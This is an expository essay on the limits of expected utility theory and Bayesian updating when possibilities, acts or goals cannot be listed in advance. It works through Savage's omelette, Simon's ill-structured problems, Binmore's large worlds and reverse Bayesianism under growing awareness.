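# The limits of formal rationality in open-ended situations, and what they mean for models of rational agents

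## What formal rationality requires, and what makes a situation open-ended

Formal rationality means reasoning or choosing by explicit rules over a set of possibilities specified in advance, as in logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Economists use these rules to model buyers and firms, philosophers use them to work out what it takes to act sensibly on one's beliefs, and computer scientists use them to define what an artificial agent ought to do. In an open-ended situation, nobody can list all the relevant possibilities, actions or goals before acting, and researchers in all these fields disagree about how much of formal rationality still applies.

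### From a worry to a table

Take someone who is wondering whether to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year, the example with which Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, introduces the subject. She starts with worries: whether she could earn a living, whether the boat is sound, whether she would miss her friends, how bad the next winter at home will be. More worries would come if she went on thinking, and so would more options, such as going for three months or sharing the boat with a friend. No formula applies to any of this yet. Before one can, she has to fix five things:

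- acts, the things she could do (live on the boat, or stay at home);
- states, the conditions outside her control that matter to the result, exactly one of which must hold (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not);
- outcomes, what she gets from each act in each state;
- utilities, numbers for how much she values each outcome;
- probabilities, numbers for how likely she thinks each state is.

Thoma fills them in like this:

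| | Boat seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an act A is the utility of its outcome in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up:

EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(A, Sₘ)

Taking the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying, so an agent who maximises expected utility sails.

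Probabilities change with evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes how. For a state S and a piece of evidence E,

p(S | E) = p(E | S) · p(S) / p(E)

where p(S | E) is the probability of S given E. An agent who conditionalises adopts p(S | E) as her new probability for S once she has learned E. Suppose, to extend Thoma's example, that she hires a surveyor who passes 90% of seaworthy boats and, by mistake, 30% of unseaworthy ones. The chance of a pass is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the boat passes, her probability that it is seaworthy rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 and the expected utility of sailing rises to 155. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, sailing is worth only 42.5, and she should stay at home. The survey moves probability between the two columns. No result of it could add a column.

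The table also needs more columns. Thoma calls it "hopelessly underspecified" because the sailor also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, and "life on a boat, no storm damage" is worth much less to her without that money. According to the philosopher James Joyce, an outcome needs more detail as long as the agent would prefer it with some further circumstance than without. Following this rule produces enormous tables, and the agent can apply it only to circumstances she can think of.

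The usual case for obeying the formula rests on consistency. If someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. Theorems about preferences also show that if an agent's ranking of a rich set of options meets certain conditions, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), we can describe her as maximising expected utility, whether or not she ever does the sum. However, in *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) note a lack of empirical evidence that the kind of inconsistency people actually show harms them.

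Consistency arguments also presuppose a set of options. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, traces how decision theorists have gradually reduced what they take as given. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, only the utilities belong to the agent, while the probabilities and outcomes are objective parts of the problem. Leonard Savage in 1954 and Richard Jeffrey in 1965 let the agent bring her own probabilities, but still took the states and outcomes as given. Savage knew the limits of this, and distinguished small worlds, in which one can follow every act to its consequences beforehand, from large ones. Steele and Stefánsson call a decision table a "roadmap" and object that the standard theory applies only once the agent has one.

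### Missing probabilities and missing lists

People often describe the trouble with open-ended situations as "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He points out that a business can manage risk even if it cannot predict any single result, because over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group, where no measured frequency exists and people act on opinion.

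This problem concerns the probability row of the table, and it need not stop the agent from applying the formula. Savage's answer is that the agent can use its own degrees of belief, which may be poor estimates but still supply the numbers. Knight himself granted that people express their opinions as so many successes in so many trials, and that for a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The harder case is an event the agent has not thought of, because the agent cannot assign even a poor probability to it. Knight's chapter gives this case one sentence, which adds "for completeness" a further factor, occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly count them as errors of judgment.

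The classic treatment of missing lists is Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave six characteristics of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply the test. It has a problem space, a representation that contains the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might consider on the way. The solver can represent every move in that space. It can also represent there all the knowledge it may acquire. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation predicts the effects of those actions with complete accuracy. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

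Designing a house meets none of these conditions. The architect starts without a definite test of a good design. A complete problem space would have to include geodesic domes, arches and A-frames, materials such as wood, ice, marble and camel hide, and every order in which the architect might do the work. Models and drawings predict the finished building poorly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs leaked, though he did not intend them to, and nobody foresaw how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

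Yet Simon concluded that no real boundary separates the two sorts of problem. An architect works on one small part of a house at a time, such as a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and that task is well structured. Meanwhile, through a second process, she notices features of the work so far and recalls new requirements, sub-goals and alternatives from memory, which change the problem she is working on. The job as a whole is therefore ill structured, even though each piece of it is well structured. Simon thought chess was the same, well structured within a move and ill structured over a game, and he saw no reason to think that AI would need any qualitatively new mechanism to handle ill-structured problems.

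This describes a practised architect well, but it mostly shifts the requirement from the problem space to memory. The problem space no longer has to be complete at the start, as long as the solver's memory already holds the right items, filed under features the solver will notice. New information can also come from outside, through instructions or the senses, though Simon conceded that a solver tends to fit this information into the categories it already has.

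### Four ways in which a situation can be open

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a conservationist in Australia, modelled on a real episode of the 1920s, who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not. She has overlooked the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. That is an unlisted state. She has also overlooked chemical control and other biological controls, which are unlisted actions. The two omissions do different damage. An unlisted state can make her sums wrong for the acts she did consider. An unlisted action leaves those sums as they were, and she correctly picks the better of two acts while a third, better than both, is missing from the table. (The real moth destroyed the cactus and did no such harm. Other introduced species in Australia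 turned out worse.)

The conservationist knows she wants fewer weeds and pests. Steele and Stefánsson take people's ends as given throughout and leave the study of ends to others. In Simon's example of designing a house, however, the goal itself is unsettled. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and Simon expects the architect to multiply that budget by 1.5 or 2. Even after the client and architect have talked at length, the aims of the design remain quite incomplete, so one cannot assign utilities to preferences the client has not yet formed.

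A situation can also lack an agreed test of success, even when everything else, including its states and actions, has been specified. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The moves and payoffs are fully specified. A player who cares only about her own payoff should accept any offer above zero. In some experiments chimpanzees behave much like this, while humans sometimes don't because they care about fairness. Pothos and Pleskac use the game to show that we have no precise notion of ideal behaviour, since it is unclear whether to judge a choice by self-interest or fairness.

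### Three criticisms and the evidence they need

Critics of formal rationality tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

One objection to formal rationality is that its ideal is right but takes too much computation to carry out. Russell and Subramanian made this argument to AI researchers in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Choosing an action takes computing time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that is certain to find the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Simon responded to this difficulty with bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time and computing power decide. His best-known model is satisficing, in which the agent searches until an option reaches a preset level of aspiration and then stops. Russell and Subramanian instead proposed bounded optimality, which means looking for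 the program that does best in a specified environment among all the programs a specified machine can run. The evidence for the objection consists of running times and proofs about computational complexity. If computation is the only obstacle, an agent with more computing power should come steadily closer to the ideal.

More computing power would not have helped the conservationist. Her case supports the missing-input claim, that a formal method cannot start without the inputs it takes as given. Starting from the wrong list may be worse, since nothing in the calculation then reveals the error. Evidence for the claim would be a decision that goes badly even though the agent calculated perfectly from what she had. Bounded optimality does not address this problem. Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and an environment as a set of states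 with one rule for what happens next and another for what the agent perceives. The sets of percepts, actions and states are all fixed before the search for the best program begins.

The impossibility claim is that no formal or computable procedure could supply the missing inputs. This is much stronger than the missing-input claim and does not follow from it. Expected utility theory starts from a finished table, but some other formal method might produce the table. Establishing impossibility would require a proof, with exact definitions of the task and of what counts as a procedure. The failure of particular programs is weak evidence because the next program may succeed, and a procedure that worked would refute the claim for the cases it covered.

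Simon's paper gives some support to both sides but doesn't settle the question. He wrote in a footnote that his concern was with what one can solve using reasonable amounts of computation, and that he was not appealing to formal undecidability (the existence of questions that no algorithm can answer). His optimism about existing mechanisms rested on a sketch of how an architect designs a house and on some early programs, none of which had designed one. He also saw that the argument would be hard to finish, because "ill structured" is a residual category, defined by what it lacks, and it is very hard to prove such a category empty while a single phenomenon in it remains unexplained.

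### Judging a decision and guiding one

A normative standard is used to judge which decision would be best or most rational, and a prescriptive standard, which Thoma calls action-guiding, is used to guide someone who has to decide. Thoma points out that expected utility theory could be a good normative standard but a bad prescriptive one if most people calculate expected utilities badly and do better with simple rules of thumb. Defenders of the formal ideal therefore have an easy reply to the claim that it demands too much computation, which is that a calculation nobody can finish may still define the right answer. Not everyone accepts this reply, and Pothos and Pleskac report continuing dispute over whether computational limits should change the standard of rationality itself.

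Missing inputs are harder to set aside in this way, because an option can only be best relative to a list of possibilities. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some saw coal as a viable alternative, and the decision did not take into account the effect of either on the climate. Steele and Stefánsson call the choice of hydropower arguably right, though the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. Judging such people by the complete list of possibilities would require a list that the judge does not have either. Steele and Stefánsson judge agents by the possibilities they are aware of, and ask what rationality requires when that awareness grows or when an agent expects it to grow. They offer their principles mainly for assessment, and do not claim that applying them in the moment would always be wise or even possible.

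For AI, this is partly a question of which theorems apply to real machines. Russell and Subramanian wrote in 1995 that the field had relied on perfect rationality as its theoretical foundation since its inception. Theories of artificial agents still often assume an expected-utility maximiser with a complete hypothesis space, meaning a set of possible descriptions of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The hypothesis space of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, includes every computable world. A designer can sometimes make the assumption of completeness true. Simon mentions Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which moved toy blocks in a simulated world. The program had a complete and accurate description of that world, so whatever it proved about the blocks was true, and guarantees that depend on a complete hypothesis space apply to it. A robot's model of a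 real room omits most of the room, including things that will matter later, and fails to predict some effects of the robot's actions. The same guarantees apply to the robot only if somebody, or something in the robot, can supply what the model left out.

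## Savage's omelette: decision theory in small and large worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, introduces his theory of decision with a problem about breakfast. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl when he comes in and offers to finish making the omelette. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl. It may be rotten, and he has to use it now or waste it. He has three acts to choose from, with six possible outcomes:

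| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (6) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelette (7) |

Savage's table has no utilities. The numbers in brackets assume that a sixth egg in the omelette is worth 3 units to the cook, and that washing a saucer or wasting a good egg costs him 1. If r is the probability that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are:

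EU(bowl) = 10(1 − r) + 0r = 10 − 10r

EU(saucer) = 9(1 − r) + 6r = 9 − 3r

EU(discard) = 6(1 − r) + 7r = 6 + r

The bowl and the saucer tie when 10 − 10r = 9 − 3r, which gives r = 1/7. The saucer and throwing the egg away tie when 9 − 3r = 6 + r, which gives r = 3/4. So the cook should use the bowl if he thinks the chance of a rotten egg is below 1/7, use the saucer if it is between 1/7 and 3/4, and throw the egg away if it is above 3/4. At a chance of 1/5, the saucer scores 8.4 and the bowl scores 8.

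Savage's book also discusses a picnic and the purchase of a car, although Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, called the omelette its only example. Both show a difficulty that is easy to miss in the omelette.

### Adding a state or an act

Savage expected someone to object that the cook may not know what his acts lead to. For example, the cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage replied that the table then needs four states, because the egg may be good or rotten, and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. He thought this solution obviously works "in the greatest generality".

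The extra states can change the recommendation. Suppose the cook thinks there is an even chance that a rotten egg would leave the omelette unpleasant but edible, with a utility of 6. If the egg is rotten, the bowl now has an average utility of 3 instead of 0, so its overall expected utility becomes 10 − 7r. This is higher than the saucer's for any r below 1/4. The cook who put the chance of a rotten egg at 1/5 should therefore switch from the saucer to the bowl, which now has an expected utility of 8.6, compared with 8.4 for the saucer.

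An egg can also look and smell fine in the saucer but carry salmonella. Suppose a cook puts the chance of a rotten egg at 1/10, so breaking the egg into the bowl is the best act in the original table. He then realises that there is also a 3% chance that the egg seems good but would make the family ill, an outcome he values at −100. Throwing such an egg away is worth 7, the same as throwing away a rotten one. The expected value of breaking the egg into the bowl is now 5.7, compared with 5.43 for the saucer and 6.13 for throwing it away, so throwing it away is now the best act.

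The states in the original table covered every case, since every egg is either rotten or not. This is true of any smaller world in Savage's sense, because it comes from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. The mistake was in the outcomes, where "six-egg omelette" was the wrong description of the result for some of the eggs that counted as good.

Adding an act can also change the answer. Old eggs tend to float, and if the cook can rely on this, he can test the egg in a glass of water before using it or throwing it away. Suppose having to empty the glass lowers his payoff by half a unit. The test is then worth 9.5 if the egg is good and 6.5 if it is rotten, for an expected value of 9.5 − 3r. This is better than the saucer at every value of r, and better than the bowl when r is above 1/14. As with the conservationist's missing methods of weed control, the calculations for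 the original acts were correct, but the list of acts was incomplete.

### Outcomes that are further decisions

If a rotten egg falls into the bowl, the table records only "no omelette", but the cook still has to find something for breakfast and appease his wife. Savage therefore replaced the single act of using the bowl with several plans, each with its own fallback, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant. An act in his theory is a complete plan, chosen once, with an instruction for every contingency. If having toast raises the value of a ruined omelette from 0 to 4, using the bowl becomes the best of the original three acts for any r below 1/3.

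Outcomes that look final can also be treated as acts with uncertain results. In Savage's car example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. The convertible is more fragile, and makes up for this only if he manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. The results of owning it therefore depend partly on what he decides later. He would keep the money if he expected illness in the family, and would buy almost anything durable if he feared inflation. Savage concluded that consequences, understood as sure experiences, are an idealisation that we can perhaps never approximate well.

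Under one of Savage's postulates, learning about the world cannot reverse a preference between two outcomes. He considers an apparent counterexample, in which a picnicker who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, prefers the suit but would switch if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage saved the postulate by treating possession of the suit as an act rather than an outcome. The outcomes are then experiences such as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. But a swim also has consequences, and repeating the correction expands the decision table to cover the rest of the picnicker's life.

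### Two proverbs

Savage accepted that this is where the theory leads. Strictly speaking, he wrote, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. He associated this view with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first proverb requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail, and to settle on one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to making such a plan, not because she might later regret it. He thought we could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, however far we reasonably cut down the states and acts.

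Savage nevertheless based his theory on the first proverb. He argued that when people cross bridges as they come to them, they confine their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap. He had no criteria for selecting these small worlds. He suspected that the selection depends on judgment and experience, and that nobody could state complete and sharply defined principles for it, though he added that everyone has a lot of practice and that people largely agree. He also considered avoiding the selection by always using the largest world, the entire past, present and future of the universe, but rejected this because the description is vague and he doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality.

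### When a small world gives the wrong probabilities

Later in the book, Savage asked when a small world agrees with the larger one it simplifies. He imagined a "grand world" whose states describe everything that could matter to the person. A small world groups these states into coarser ones and treats some grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, as if they were sure outcomes. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if the person's preferences in it satisfy all seven of his postulates, so that she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. It is a real microcosm only if those probabilities and her utilities agree with the ones she has in the grand world.

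Savage found, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm always agree. The probabilities may not. Let P(B) be the grand-world probability of an event B, and let h and g be two small-world outcomes, with h the better one on average. The probability of B that we would infer from her small-world choices is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Here E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is the average advantage if B occurs. Q equals P only if the average advantage of h is the same whether or not B occurs.

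Suppose Jones has a 50% chance of getting a job out of town. A car is worth 30 units to him if he gets the job and 10 if he doesn't, so its average value is 20. A ticket that wins him the car only if he gets the job is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. A ticket in an ordinary lottery with a 75% chance of the car is worth the same, 0.75 × 20 = 15. Jones is indifferent between the two tickets, so anyone who inferred his beliefs from his choices would conclude that he thinks the job 75% likely. If Jones used that figure to decide whether to give up his flat, he would be using the wrong number. Checking his choices between tickets against the postulates would not reveal the problem, because those choices are consistent.

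An ordinary lottery avoids this problem, because the numbers drawn from a drum don't affect how useful a car is. Savage gave this as a case where one can be confident of having a real microcosm. For most events, checking for one means working out how the outcomes fare across the grand world, which is the analysis the small world was supposed to replace. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he could not find a usable test for one and called this "to say the least, ground for caution".

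### Binmore on where prior probabilities come from

The game theorist Ken Binmore drew a much stronger conclusion from the two proverbs. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), he defined a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one with some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. In *Rational Decisions* (2008), he argued that Bayesian decision theory is inadequate in large worlds such as scientific discovery and macroeconomics, and proposed an extension of the theory to cover them.

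Binmore also says Savage called it ridiculous to use the theory outside a small world. But Savage used the word "ridiculous" about planning one's whole life in advance, and he went on to recommend cutting large problems down until the theory fits. The two also mean different things by a small world. Savage's agent creates one by narrowing her attention, while for Binmore the situation determines whether she is in one.

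Binmore's argument, which does not depend on that quotation, begins by asking why anyone should obey the axioms. Savage used them to check his own decisions for consistency. If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt uncomfortable and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. In Binmore's reading, the agent also checks its beliefs about everything it might learn.

Suppose the cook first guesses that the egg has a 0.1 chance of being rotten. He then asks himself what he would think if he found the box and read the date on it. He would put the chance at 0.5 if the eggs were out of date and 0.1 if they were in date, and he thinks these two cases are equally likely. His chance of a rotten egg should then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, not 0.1. The difference affects his choice, because he would use the bowl at 0.1 and the saucer at 0.3. He has to revise at least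 one of these judgments, and he may decide that his first guess was careless.

If he could repeat this for every piece of evidence that might ever reach him, all his judgments would eventually fit together. He could then work out a single prior distribution from which Bayes' rule recovers every one of them. In this account the agent arrives at the prior last, and Bayes' rule is bookkeeping that saves him from remembering each judgment separately. Bayesians usually describe the reverse, an agent who starts from a prior and updates it.

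In a large world nobody can finish this process. If the cook learns that the power failed while he was away, a possibility he had never considered, he has not checked his earlier judgments against it. He may sensibly rethink them from scratch, even if the result differs from what Bayes' rule would give. Binmore therefore thinks the axioms are not compelling where looking ahead is impossible. Consistency also has to be weighed against accuracy. Physicists still use quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

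The argument works well against the idea that a rational agent must always have a prior ready, but it is less clear how far it limits the everyday use of the theory. Taken strictly, the requirement to consider all possible evidence would rule out the omelette too, since a cook could keep thinking of evidence about eggs for a long time. Yet the cook found a real mistake by comparing 0.1 with 0.3, although he had looked ahead at only one piece of evidence. Consistency therefore seems to have some authority over the judgments an agent has actually compared, but not over possibilities he has never considered.

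### Refining the table, and when to stop

Bayesians can reply that all applied decision analysis uses simplified tables, and that analysts check a table by refining it. James Joyce even requires a decision theory to work at this scale. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports his objection that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life.

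In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) defended refinement against the statistician George Box, who had argued that Bayesian methods work within a model but are inadequate for testing one. Lindley agreed that a judgment made in a small world may look incoherent from a larger one. He proposed enlarging the small world with more data or parameters and comparing the two by the ordinary rules of probability.

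The cook might treat each egg as having an independent 1/10 chance of being rotten. If the first five eggs in a new box are all rotten, his model gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 100,000. He then thinks that the shop's refrigerator might have failed and nine eggs in ten gone bad, in which case the probability of five rotten eggs in a row is 0.59. Even if he had given such a failure only one chance in a thousand beforehand, the odds in favour of it are now about 59 to 1.

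Bayes' rule handles the comparison well, but the cook had to think of the refrigerator first. Lindley grants this, and considers it essential to think about how to enlarge the small world and what the alternatives to it are. Until someone produces an alternative that makes the data more probable, he says, the old hypothesis remains plausible and we must accept the surprise. He thinks this helps explain why scientists keep using theories that have failed a test.

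Savage suggested a way to complete the list without specifying the missing possibilities. *G.A. Barnard's 101st Birthday* (2016) reproduces an exchange in which the statistician G. A. Barnard asked him whether the need to list hypotheses exhaustively was important. Savage answered that one can always add a catch-all, "something else". He conceded that the probability of any particular observation given this catch-all is likely to be very vague, but thought the catch-all itself is usually very improbable. In a decision table, it needs utilities as well as a probability. The cook has no idea what utility to enter for breaking the egg into the bowl if "something else" is true, and the salmonella case showed that a possibility with a probability of only 3% can determine the choice.

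A decision-maker also can't easily tell from a table whether it needs more work. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, shows this with Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens. The first sailors think they can either pass near the Sirens' island and arrive early, or make a detour and arrive late, so they pass near it. Once a sailor knows that everyone who hears the Sirens stays and dies, the detour becomes the better choice. The sorceress Circe then tells Odysseus that he can plug the crew's ears with wax, which makes passing near the island best again. Finally, she suggests that he leave his own ears open and have himself tied to the mast, so that he can hear the song and survive. A sailor who stopped at the second stage would have made the best choice in his table, but he could not have learned from the table that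 wax was an option.

Hammond turns refinement into a procedure. After each decision, the agent keeps the part of the decision tree that is still relevant, enriches it, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. If a branch is too complicated to follow, the agent cuts it off and uses an estimate of the value of the rest. Hammond thinks that Simon's satisficing makes more sense as a way of choosing how much detail to put in a model than as a way of choosing within it. Some chess programs get their estimates by simulating many continuations of the game, and the rules of chess determine which continuations are legal. Planners who want to deepen a village's well have no such rules for identifying the possible consequences, such as a lower water table under the neighbouring villages.

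Whether the Bayesian reply needs a criterion for when to stop refining depends on how much it is meant to defend. A working analyst can manage without one, because she can calculate how likely and how bad an omission would have to be to change her choice. For example, if the cook thinks the chance of a rotten egg is only 1/100, the chance of a hidden illness worth −100 would have to exceed about 3.5% before he should throw the egg away. This calculation is useful if the analyst has a rough idea of what she might have missed. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, defends a similarly modest use of the theory. He regards small worlds as things people construct, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The comparison is convincing in some cases, but in others a different argument is better.

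The reply does need a stopping criterion if it is supposed to show that maximising expected utility is the whole of rational choice, because stopping is itself a choice. The agent could try to calculate whether more refinement is worth the effort, but she would need another table for that, with probabilities for what the refinement might reveal. Savage noticed a similar problem when he considered treating calculation as an act to be decided on. He suspected that any formal attempt to do this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", but said he had not explored the possibility carefully. His discussion supports the missing-input claim but does not establish the impossibility claim, because he did not prove that no general principles for selecting small worlds exist.

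## Learning of a possibility that nobody had listed

Awareness growth occurs when an agent starts to consider a possibility she had not represented at all, as when Savage's cook first thinks of salmonella. It often happens without any new evidence, because a friend mentions the possibility or the agent happens to think of it. She then has to assign a probability to the new possibility and decide whether and how to change the probabilities she already had.

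### Why Bayes' rule cannot find the newcomer

Suppose a gardener thinks that tomorrow will be either rainy, with probability 0.3, or dry, with probability 0.7, and has never thought of hail. Bayes' rule computes a hypothesis's new probability from its old one, and she has no old probability for hail. Her two probabilities also add up to 1, so she is certain that tomorrow will be rainy or dry. Conditionalising never lowers a certainty, so whatever evidence she gets, the probabilities of rain and dry weather will still add up to 1.

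A low probability would not have caused this problem. The cook who thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the refrigerator had failed still came to believe it had after five rotten eggs in a row.

A probability of zero is harder to classify. Bayes' rule cannot raise it, since zero times anything is zero, but the agent at least knows what she has ruled out. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) deal with both zero-probability events and unlisted possibilities in *Reverse Bayesianism*. A Newtonian physicist could describe light from a moving torch arriving at the ordinary speed of light, but thought it impossible. Columbus could think of drowning, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent.

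### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule is that when awareness grows, the ratios among the old possibilities stay fixed. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the probability before the growth and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the gardener learns about hail and gives it a probability of 0.1. She splits the remaining 0.9 between rain and dry weather in the old ratio of 3 to 7, so rain gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and dry weather gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If a forecast later rules out hail, conditionalising divides both numbers by 0.9, which restores the original 0.3 and 0.7. Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism" because it does the reverse of conditionalising.

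They derive the rule from conditions on choices. The agent must maximise expected utility at each level of awareness. Her ranking of lotteries with known chances must not depend on which acts are available. Finally, a discovery must not change her preferences about what happens in the old states. If two bets differ only in what they pay in rain or dry weather, and pay the same in hail, then becoming aware of hail must not change which bet she prefers.

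These conditions fix the old ratios and her attitude to risk, but not the probability of hail. Suppose covering the seedlings takes 2 units of effort and hail would destroy 40 units' worth of uncovered plants. She should cover them if the chance of hail is above 0.05. She satisfies every axiom whether she gives hail a probability of 0.1 and covers them or gives it 0.02 and leaves them uncovered. The axioms don't determine how bad hail would be for her either. An economist could infer her probability for hail from the bets she accepts afterwards, but this doesn't help her decide which bets to accept. Karni and Vierø claim only that their theory makes it possible to predict behaviour "at least partially" when something unforeseen occurs.

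### Splitting an old possibility

Hail was a new possibility alongside the old ones. The gardener might instead realise that rain can be drizzle or a downpour. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call the first kind of change expansion and the second refinement. After a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping their ratios means keeping their probabilities. The probabilities of drizzle and downpour must add up to 0.3, but the rule does not determine how to divide it between them.

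Both kinds of change arise in Karni and Vierø's model because they build states out of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine states, five of them new. Adding a third act while keeping two consequences gives eight, because each of the four old states splits in two. A nuclear chain reaction is an example of a new act with old consequences, since people knew about explosions and electricity long before physicists discovered that it could produce them.

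Splitting a possibility into finer ones can give an agent a reason to change the old probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about a friend's politics and assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then learns that liberals can be either classical liberals or ordoliberals. He still has no information about how common any of these views is, so he might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four. This makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", but reverse Bayesianism requires the two to stay equally likely.

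### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

In Steele and Stefánsson's most persuasive counterexample, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not considered. You now find an affair less likely than before, relative to their being just warm friends.

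For example, suppose that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. You thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair but only 0.005 if they were friends. After you saw the visit, the odds of an affair were 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.005, or about 11 to 1. Once you think of the party, you realise that friends might well meet in secret just before your birthday, and you raise the 0.005 to 0.1. The odds are now 0.05 to 0.09, so friendship is almost twice as likely as an affair. Thinking of the party changed the odds without any new evidence about that evening, because it gave you an explanation of the visit that fits friendship much better than an affair, though you had already listed both possibilities.

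Steele and Stefánsson also use the example of the theory of relativity, which changed physicists' confidence that the measured speed of light does not depend on how fast the observer is moving. Physicists came to accept the theory as well as to know about it, partly because of ordinary evidence, so this example does not isolate the effect of learning about the theory. Their example of splitting avoids this problem. A filmgoer knows that the local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language may be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. Since she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

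### Attempts to rescue the rule

One could defend the rule by saying that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the ratio between the original propositions never changed. Steele and Stefánsson reject this defence as ad hoc. It would also leave the rule with little practical use, since you want to know how likely an affair is after you have thought of the party.

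Another defence divides the change into two steps. Awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and ordinary learning then changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal version, in which reverse Bayesianism holds for the whole change only if the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd event with nothing to prompt it. In the party example, however, it does have a prompt, because you have the visit to reconsider. Your odds from before that evening can stay at 1 to 9 while you reconsider what the visit shows. The defence therefore works better here than they allow, but it preserves the ratio between your earlier beliefs rather than your present ones. You also still have to choose the 0.1 that reversed your conclusion.

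Other proposals restrict the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out some of the old states, and then only the ratios among the remaining states have to stay fixed. Steele and Stefánsson consider a weaker principle: your new probabilities, conditional on one of the old possibilities being true, should match your old probabilities. This allows some changes that reverse Bayesianism forbids, but only for expansions. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the principle forbids just as much as reverse Bayesianism does, and the filmgoer is a counterexample to it too.

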